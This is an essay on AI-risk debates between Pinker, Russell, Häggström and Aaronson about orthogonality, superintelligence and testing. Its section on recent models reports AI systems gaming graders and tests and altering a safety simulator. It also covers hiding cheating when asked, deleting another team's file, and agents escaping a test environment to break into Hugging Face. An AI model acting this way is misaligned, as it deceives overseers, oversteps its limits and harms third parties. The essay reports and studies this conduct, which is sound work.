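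Some AI risk researchers illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded when there are few outages and its code passes safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

Pinker could object to the proof's assumptions. In the basic version, the machine can't infer anything from how people value one outcome about how they value any other, and in the extended version it can generalize only within fixed groups of outcomes. Real preferences have far more pattern than the proof assumes, and a machine that has read most of what people have written may learn a good deal of it. Marklund and colleagues grant that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective are benign and that designers can usually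 patch the flaw. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a little information about what people want is enough for a sufficiently constrained machine to do better than having no machine.

### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Pinker thinks that if a machine learned human preferences in detail, that would be enough to prevent the dopamine drip. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defended a similar idea in 2021. They argued that superintelligence by definition includes superhuman ethical reasoning, so a superintelligent Go player that considered killing everyone to improve its chances of winning should also realize that this would be wrong.

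Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine can consider a moral claim without accepting it, and can accept it without acting on it. The Go player can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, it will correctly conclude that killing them does not have negative utility, other things being equal. If it means breaking the Ten Commandments or increasing suffering, the machine can agree that killing everyone would do that. Häggström imagines it reacting with "Yes, but so what", since it cares only about Go.

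People often know what somebody else wants without wanting it themselves. A con man has to understand his victims well, and that understanding makes him more dangerous. Häggström's own comparison is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot.

Häggström allows an exception, conceding that his argument fails if the assumptions behind Brett Hall's optimism are true and that part of his reasoning takes for granted that they aren't. He doubts those assumptions, but a machine builder who shares his uncertainty still has a risk to deal with. Pinker's argument doesn't use this exception. It requires a machine that treats human wishes as reasons to act, and Pinker can say that engineers will build one without contradicting Häggström's paper.

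### Brakes, tests and clicks

Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything, and he doubted that AI researchers needed warnings against absurd projects. He conceded, perhaps with some irony, that he might have overestimated their common sense.

Russell answered that engineers can't reliably test even ordinary products. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an error in the circuitry. (Russell said the error was in multiplication, but the famous Pentium bug was in division.) Trying to prove the design correct mathematically would have exposed the error, but such proofs cover only what happens inside a chip. To be sure of a powerful AI, testers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the AI might use it. Russell thought testing could give people very little confidence, though he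 didn't want them to stop doing it.

That is a strong argument against relying on one test before a worldwide launch, but a weaker one against a gradual release, in which people give a system a little power, watch what happens and decide whether to give it more. Gradual release fails if a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, or if, as in the table, the damage begins only after a long run of improvements.

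Russell's best example of a bad objective came from social media. By Russell's account, Facebook's Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told him that there was no real risk because only very stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant a goal like optimizing click-through (choosing posts by how often people click on them). LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was "the incorrect objective."

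The story refutes the idea that competent engineers at a rich company would never do such a thing. The company did notice and change course, as Pinker would expect, but only after the system had reached a vast number of people. The debate ended there, and Pinker didn't respond to the example.

Pinker had responded to a similar argument from Russell shortly before. Russell, borrowing from the inventor Danny Hillis, compared the fossil fuel industry to a machine that maximizes profit regardless of the damage and has so far outwitted everyone else. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the external damage. His explanation is more accurate about motives, but the objective it describes still leaves out something people value.

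### Evidence from recent models

In 2020 the two men had few real cases to argue about. Researchers have since found many in language models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, an automated grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may therefore learn to get high scores without doing what its developers intended.

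Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

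This is close to the distinction Häggström drew. The late snapshot had learned what the company's leaders wanted but usually did what the grader wanted, sometimes after acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning. Further training had made it more sensitive to the grader. But these were unfinished models, the researchers had planted their beliefs, and the harm was a broken promise in a test. Researchers also can't tell from this method whether a model seeks the grader's approval as a final goal or an instrumental one.

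Finished models cheat too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute cheated on some computer security tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. The institute counted an action as cheating only if it went outside the task's permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and it hadn't prompted any model to cheat.

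Some AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often they do so across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is a small example of Russell's problem, because the agent met its goal by ignoring something its users cared about.

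An incident in July 2026 was more serious. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. This was not a catastrophe either, but the agents attacked a real company to do better on a test.

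Gray Swan's figures give Pinker's view some support. One developer's model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred and another's in most runs, so developers can probably do a lot to reduce cheating, and customers can now compare the results. But a low rate on a test may not hold elsewhere. If a model's goal is to get its grader's approval, looking honest serves that goal whenever the model detects a likely test, and Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 seems to do this.

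AI agents can also aim to pass a test instead of doing the work it is meant to check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating spread even when it was caught, with 34% of agents cheating after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

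### The second charge of misreading

Russell and Häggström argue that premise 3 tacitly includes good goals in the meaning of intelligence. Pinker's wording is open to this objection because he equates intelligence with balancing goals. If these are whatever goals a machine happens to have, they need not include human welfare. If they are the goals that people would want the machine to have, then intelligence does bring particular goals with it, which contradicts premise 1.

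Pinker's defense is that he is describing what designers would build. Nobody would want or buy a machine that ignored everything except paperclips, so the machines people make will have many goals and some grasp of what their users mean. This argument is consistent with premise 1 and quite plausible, and his critics miss it when they treat him as only defining a word. He is also right that their most vivid stories use a single goal. The one about a machine that gives people tumors in order to cure cancer comes from Russell's book. But on this reading, premise 3 offers no protection by itself. Safety depends entirely on premise 4, and the designers have to succeed in carrying out their good intentions.

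Russell wants designers to build something that resembles Pinker's idea of an intelligent machine. It would be uncertain about what people want and would treat their behavior as evidence. Pinker expects this good sense to come with competent engineering, whereas Russell thinks the field has to abandon the standard model to get it. Even so, Russell said in the debate that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and strong restrictions on further development if nobody could solve the problem. He also admitted that his design could fail, because human preferences change and a machine might find it easier to alter them than to satisfy them.

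## Aaronson and Pinker on superintelligence and on intelligence and morality

Pinker's fifth premise is that "superintelligence" names no real mechanism. If that is true, the danger is limited even if his critics are right about everything else, because a machine with a harmful goal can do only as much damage as its abilities allow. Aaronson, whose field is quantum computing, disputed the premise in 2018 and argued with Pinker about it in 2022.

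### The review of *Enlightenment Now*

In his 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson recommended the book and said he shared most of its values. He didn't consider AI the most pressing threat, because he expected more ordinary ones to come first. But he found Pinker's arguments about AI weak.

Pinker had described the mind as a bundle of special-purpose gadgets. Aaronson agreed that minds have such gadgets, such as a cat's hunting instincts, but thought there was also a general ability to solve problems. In his view, Newton had more of this ability than an imaginary dunce called Roofus McDoofus, who had more of it than a chicken. Newton's brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on whatever food his ancestors could find, and Aaronson saw no reason to think it came anywhere near the limits set by physics.

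Pinker argued that the physical world constrains any AI. Aaronson replied by imagining a mammoth that sees the first humans and reasons that it is bigger and stronger than these clever apes, and that intelligence is only one factor among many. The mammoth would have been right in the short run, since cleverness alone doesn't produce spears. Aaronson estimated that humans took between 10,000 and a million years to overwhelm the other animals. This partly supports Pinker, who thinks all knowledge grows by trial and error, as human knowledge did during those years, but the mammoths still died out.

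Aaronson also noticed the conflict between premises 1 and 3 that came up again in Russell's debate with Pinker. If intelligence is separate from motives, a highly intelligent system can pursue a goal that looks insane to us. He doubted that the builders' good sense would be enough. People had built nuclear weapons for what seemed excellent reasons, and an AI would be harder to contain because others can copy its code.

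### As many intelligences as goals

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published the first round of his exchange with Pinker that June, shortly before he began a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Pinker defined intelligence, much as he had before, as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is smart for a team that wants to win is stupid for one that wants to lose, and it may work under professional rules but not under college ones. Pinker argued that goals are neither intelligent nor stupid, so something outside the system has to supply them, and that no physical system can foresee everything. He concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers will therefore build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

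The conclusion doesn't follow, and his basketball example shows why. A player who wants to lose without anyone noticing needs to know which plays would win. Reading opponents and predicting where the ball will go are useful to him whether he wants to win or lose. The goal determines which action is intelligent, but the same ability can serve opposite goals. Memory, language and arithmetic are useful for so many goals that parents send children to school long before anyone knows what goals they will have.

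The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis. Under that thesis, two machines could be equally intelligent and have different goals, which assumes that their intelligence can be compared. The comparison would make no sense if each goal had its own kind of intelligence. Pinker could fall back on Hume's narrower point that reason doesn't supply goals, but that point doesn't limit how capable a machine can be.

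The No Free Lunch theorem resembles Pinker's argument. If a method guesses each coin flip in a sequence from the flips before it, it will be right half the time on average over all possible sequences of a given length, so no method is better than the others in general. When a reader cited the theorem in July, Aaronson replied in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that almost nobody cares how a method does in a completely random world. The real world is full of patterns, and without them human brains wouldn't work either.

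### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of a computer that simulated the brain of Einstein at his peak, neuron by neuron, and ran it a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, he said, such machines would soon dominate intellectual life.

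Aaronson used this example to show that something most people would call superintelligent is possible in principle, though he didn't expect real AI to work this way. The example depends only on the computational theory of mind, which Pinker accepts. Whether anyone can build such a thing is then an engineering question.

Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He said Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and had thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. It wasn't clear to Pinker that a system that made such pronouncements in seconds should be called superintelligent. That is fair, but a machine could be useless at politics and still be centuries ahead in physics. One commenter, Mateus Araújo, said that a machine that came up with relativity in a couple of hours would be superintelligent enough for him.

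Pinker's stronger objection was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory takes *n* binary digits to write down, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidates. A thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search cover theories only about ten digits longer in the same time, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Pinker argued that speed therefore hardly matters compared with the quality of thought that tells a scientist where to look.

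Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Because the simulation is of Einstein, it already has his shortcuts through the space of theories, and the speed-up is in addition to them. If a discovery took Einstein eight years, the simulation would need about three days, however many wrong theories there were to avoid.

This answers the objection for any theory that Einstein's way of thinking would have reached, but it is less clear how many more such theories there were. Aaronson allowed that another thousand years might have added little, though he called that a radical view. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist on Pinker's side, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity and atoms, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. Einstein spent decades on a fruitless alternative to quantum mechanics. But Aaronson's scenario includes many different thinkers,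 who wouldn't all get stuck in the same place.

Pinker's point about experiments holds up better. Particle accelerators and clinical trials run at the world's pace, he argued, so a thousandfold faster scientist doesn't mean a thousandfold faster science. To put rough numbers on this, let *f* be the share of a research project that consists of thinking, and let the rest be waiting for results. Thinking a thousand times faster then speeds up the whole project by a factor of

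1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/1000).

If thinking takes up half of the project's time, the project goes about twice as fast. At 90% it goes about ten times as fast, and at 99% about 91 times. Pinker is right that these gains are far below a thousandfold, but a tenfold gain would still fit a century of research into ten years.

The share also varies by field. Araújo argued that the physics behind special relativity was in place by 1862, 43 years before Einstein's paper, so a better thinker could have found the theory without waiting for another experiment. A cancer drug, however, needs a trial, and better thinking can't make patients respond sooner.

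### The general factor and Superman

In July the argument turned to IQ. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin, a blogger, pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g*, the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical measure of what their scores have in common. Constantin asked whether *g* might still make sense at levels well above the highest yet seen in a human.

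Pinker replied that *g* measures differences among people and doesn't explain how thinking works. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, which lets a magazine give each car an overall score, but nobody can design a supervehicle by imagining a higher score. He added that if superintelligence just meant very high marks on IQ tests, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits better than any person. Pinker is right about *g*. The correlation among people may come from something as simple as healthier brain tissue, and we can learn little about machines from it, but Aaronson's Einstein example doesn't depend on *g*.

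Pinker then compared superintelligence to the superpowers in comic books. Anyone can imagine a being with flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. But no single physiology produces all those powers, he argued, and nobody will get them by scaling up steroids. Engineers build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, using different technology for each.

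Aaronson replied that an idea can be coherent without being physically possible. By coherent he meant, roughly, that we could recognise an example if we saw one. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but presumably impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. He had understood Pinker to be saying that superintelligence was like the square circle. If Pinker now granted that we would recognise superintelligence, for instance in a being as far above von Neumann as von Neumann was above the average person, Aaronson argued that Pinker needed to explain why it was physically impossible.

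Pinker said he meant that "superintelligence" is a word that "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson answered that the same was once true of the computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would bundle talking to friends, playing music, ordering food and doing difficult calculations into one imaginary device.

The computer is a good answer to the Superman comparison because all those tasks consist of processing information, and one machine can do them all with the right programs. Flight and X-ray vision have no such common mechanism. Pinker could still reply that each task needs its own program, and that these programs are the separate gadgets he describes. That was a reasonable position for most of the history of computing, but it is harder to defend for a single trained network that translates, writes code and proves theorems.

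### Generality without a definition

Russell had tried a different approach in his 2020 debate with Pinker. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, he agrees that intelligence has no single scale. He says that chimpanzees that have learned what digits are can memorize 20-digit telephone numbers, which humans can't do. So he starts from Go, which machines already play better than people, and lists what makes it easier than ordinary life.

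| | Go | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| What the player sees | The whole position | Only part of what matters |
| Rules | The player knows them all | The player has to learn many of them |
| Possible actions | A couple of hundred moves at a time | Some 600 muscles, each able to act about ten times a second |
| Length | A couple of hundred moves | Plans that last for years |

At the rate Russell gives, a person could make a trillion muscle movements in a little over five years. AI researchers try to remove such restrictions while keeping the quality of the decisions. A system that needed none of them would make better decisions in the world at large than people do. In 2020 Russell called such a system conceivable. He thought it would require major breakthroughs and was fairly confident that it would arrive by the end of the century.

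Pinker's complaint that nobody can define superintelligence is weak here, because each restriction is a definite technical problem. When Russell said that the world is too complicated for engineers to test a powerful system fully, Pinker replied that it must then be too complicated for the system to master. No machine can calculate how billions of people will react, or learn physics without experiments. These limits rule out an omniscient machine, but a machine could outdo people just by predicting somewhat better than they do.

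Others infer from AI's blunders that general intelligence is far off. Häggström criticized this argument in 2021 and listed Pinker's 2018 book among its sources. One popular example was a camera system that followed a linesman's bald head instead of the ball during a football match. Häggström pointed out that people use "common sense" for whatever humans still do better than AI. An AI could equally cite humans' weakness at chess to show that they have no common sense. On this usage, AI will have failures of common sense until it catches up with humans at everything, so these failures can't show that catching up is far off.

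He added that an AI might not need common sense to take over. Researchers had built a program that solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze, at a superhuman level. It apparently never learned that a box in a corner is stuck there, which every human player soon notices. Häggström thought that skill with language might matter more for gaining power, and nobody knew how much scaling up language models would improve it.

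His first point is sound, though the number and kind of failures can be evidence about how much is missing. The Sokoban example is weaker. The program works in a tiny world where a mistake does no harm, while a mistake could expose a machine trying to seize power. The example does show that people can't infer a machine's limits from what a human would need in order to do the same job.

### The forecasts of 2022

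Aaronson expected everyone to know vastly more by the end of the decade. He suggested watching, among other things, whether language models learn to reject absurd premises, stop contradicting themselves, or produce original mathematical proofs. In a comment, he gave "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as an example of a narrow goal at which an AI might one day beat the best humans.

In November 2026, an AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

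Pinker doubted that larger successors to GPT-3 would stop making the blunders that his allies Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in it. He thought the models had no picture of the world, and said nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. People now use its successors for both. Pinker may have been right that size alone wouldn't stop the blunders, since developers have also changed how they train the models. But he expected progress to come from specialized tools, and much of the progress has come from general models.

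He wasn't the only one to misjudge this. In 2020 Russell also thought that deep learning would stall unless researchers brought back older methods, and said he smiled when people expected scaling alone to produce superhuman intelligence. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson's admission that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He used to tell people that computing power wasn't magical pixie dust and that finding out how to use it might take centuries.

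Aaronson had also asked Pinker why language models were learning mathematics in the same order as people. The models had mastered arithmetic first, then word problems with several steps, and were still failing at elite competitions. He thought this would be a bizarre coincidence if there were no such thing as mathematical ability. The training data might explain the order, though, because people write down far more easy mathematics than hard. The proof of a famous open problem is better evidence of a real ability, since no one had written down the answer for a model to copy.

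All this concerns what machines can do, and it makes premise 5 much weaker. It doesn't show what they will want, so it doesn't affect Pinker's claim that intelligence brings no wish for power. His point about experiments also still holds, though it matters least in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for results from the outside world.

### From reasoning to fairness

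If machines can become very capable, it matters whether good goals might come with the capability. Pinker and Aaronson have each suggested a link between thinking well and behaving well. Pinker gave his version early in the 2020 debate. Reason alone doesn't supply moral goals, he said, but it doesn't take much to get from one to the other:

1. An agent's interests depend on how others treat it.
2. It therefore has to persuade them to treat it well.
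3. It can't persuade them by saying that only its interests count because it is itself, since any of them could say the same.
4. So whatever it demands for itself it must grant to the others, as in the Golden Rule.

Pinker offered this as an account of what our goals ought to be and didn't claim that it would make an AI safe. It would fail as a safeguard at the first step if a machine didn't depend on anyone. People don't negotiate with chickens, and a machine that ran its own power stations and factories might have as little reason to negotiate with people. Pinker could better reply that an AI needs human cooperation for its chips and electricity, but that would protect people only for as long as the AI needed them.

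The second step also has gaps, because an agent can influence people with threats, payments and lies as well as arguments. An agent that argues for fair treatment may do so only because it works. The third step shows that a certain argument is bad, but an agent can stop using that argument without changing what it wants.

Impartiality does not guarantee a decent goal either. The principle of the paperclip machine from the earlier sections, that everyone's atoms should become paperclips, applies equally to all, including the machine itself. Impartiality would lead the machine to promote human welfare only if its goals already gave weight to people's interests.

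### The Pretty Large Angle Thesis

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He attributed his lack of terror partly to being bullied as a child, which had taught him to hate the fear of clever outsiders. The case against a superintelligent alien reminded him of that fear.

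Aaronson also wrote that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and that it helped to end slavery and emancipate women. Anyone who believes this, he argued, can't also believe that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant person can live for heroin, but he thought it took some effort to separate intelligence and goals so completely. He proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality.

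The joke has an exact meaning in statistics. If two traits are represented as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. At 90 degrees the correlation is zero. At 75 degrees, for example, it is about 0.26, so more intelligent minds would be somewhat more moral on average, but many would still be immoral.

Aaronson's main historical evidence was the Second World War. He argued that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the better scientists. One reader objected by citing Fritz Haber, the chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Another pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against the Nazis, for a regime that was purging its own intellectuals. The second objection is hard to answer because it separates winning from being good. Aaronson replied to the first that the Allies still had the better scientists.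 He added that in his experience kindness has nothing to do with education, but that he thinks education is related to good moral judgment in unfamiliar situations.

The discussion continued in the comments on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an April 2023 post that builds on his argument. One commenter said they had never realised that academics believed college makes people more ethical, and suggested testing whether it does.

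Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, made the most important objection, which was that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and, lately, much of their culture. Humans therefore start from similar places, and their values may change in similar ways as they learn more and think about them. A different kind of mind could also reflect on its goals and settle on different ones. Yudkowsky said there are many sets of goals that a mind could have, examine and see no reason to change, and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't have to end up with a friendly set.

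Aaronson answered that he had never denied that such machines were possible, and that his claim was about the ones people are likely to build. He expected them to resemble GPT, which learns about the world together with how to behave in it. That is a reasonable hope for systems trained on human writing, but what a model learns about human values needn't become its goal. In the 2026 experiment with OpenAI's o3, the late snapshot learned what the company's leaders wanted but still usually did what its grader rewarded.

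A commenter asked Aaronson why comparisons with humans made him so confident. He replied that they didn't, and that they only lowered his estimate of the danger until he could no longer tell whether AI was more likely to destroy the world or to save it. He conceded more later, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case for the danger in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a post about the book, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and that "the least I can do is update". He hadn't settled the question of orthogonality, and announced in the same post that he would debate it with Soares that weekend.
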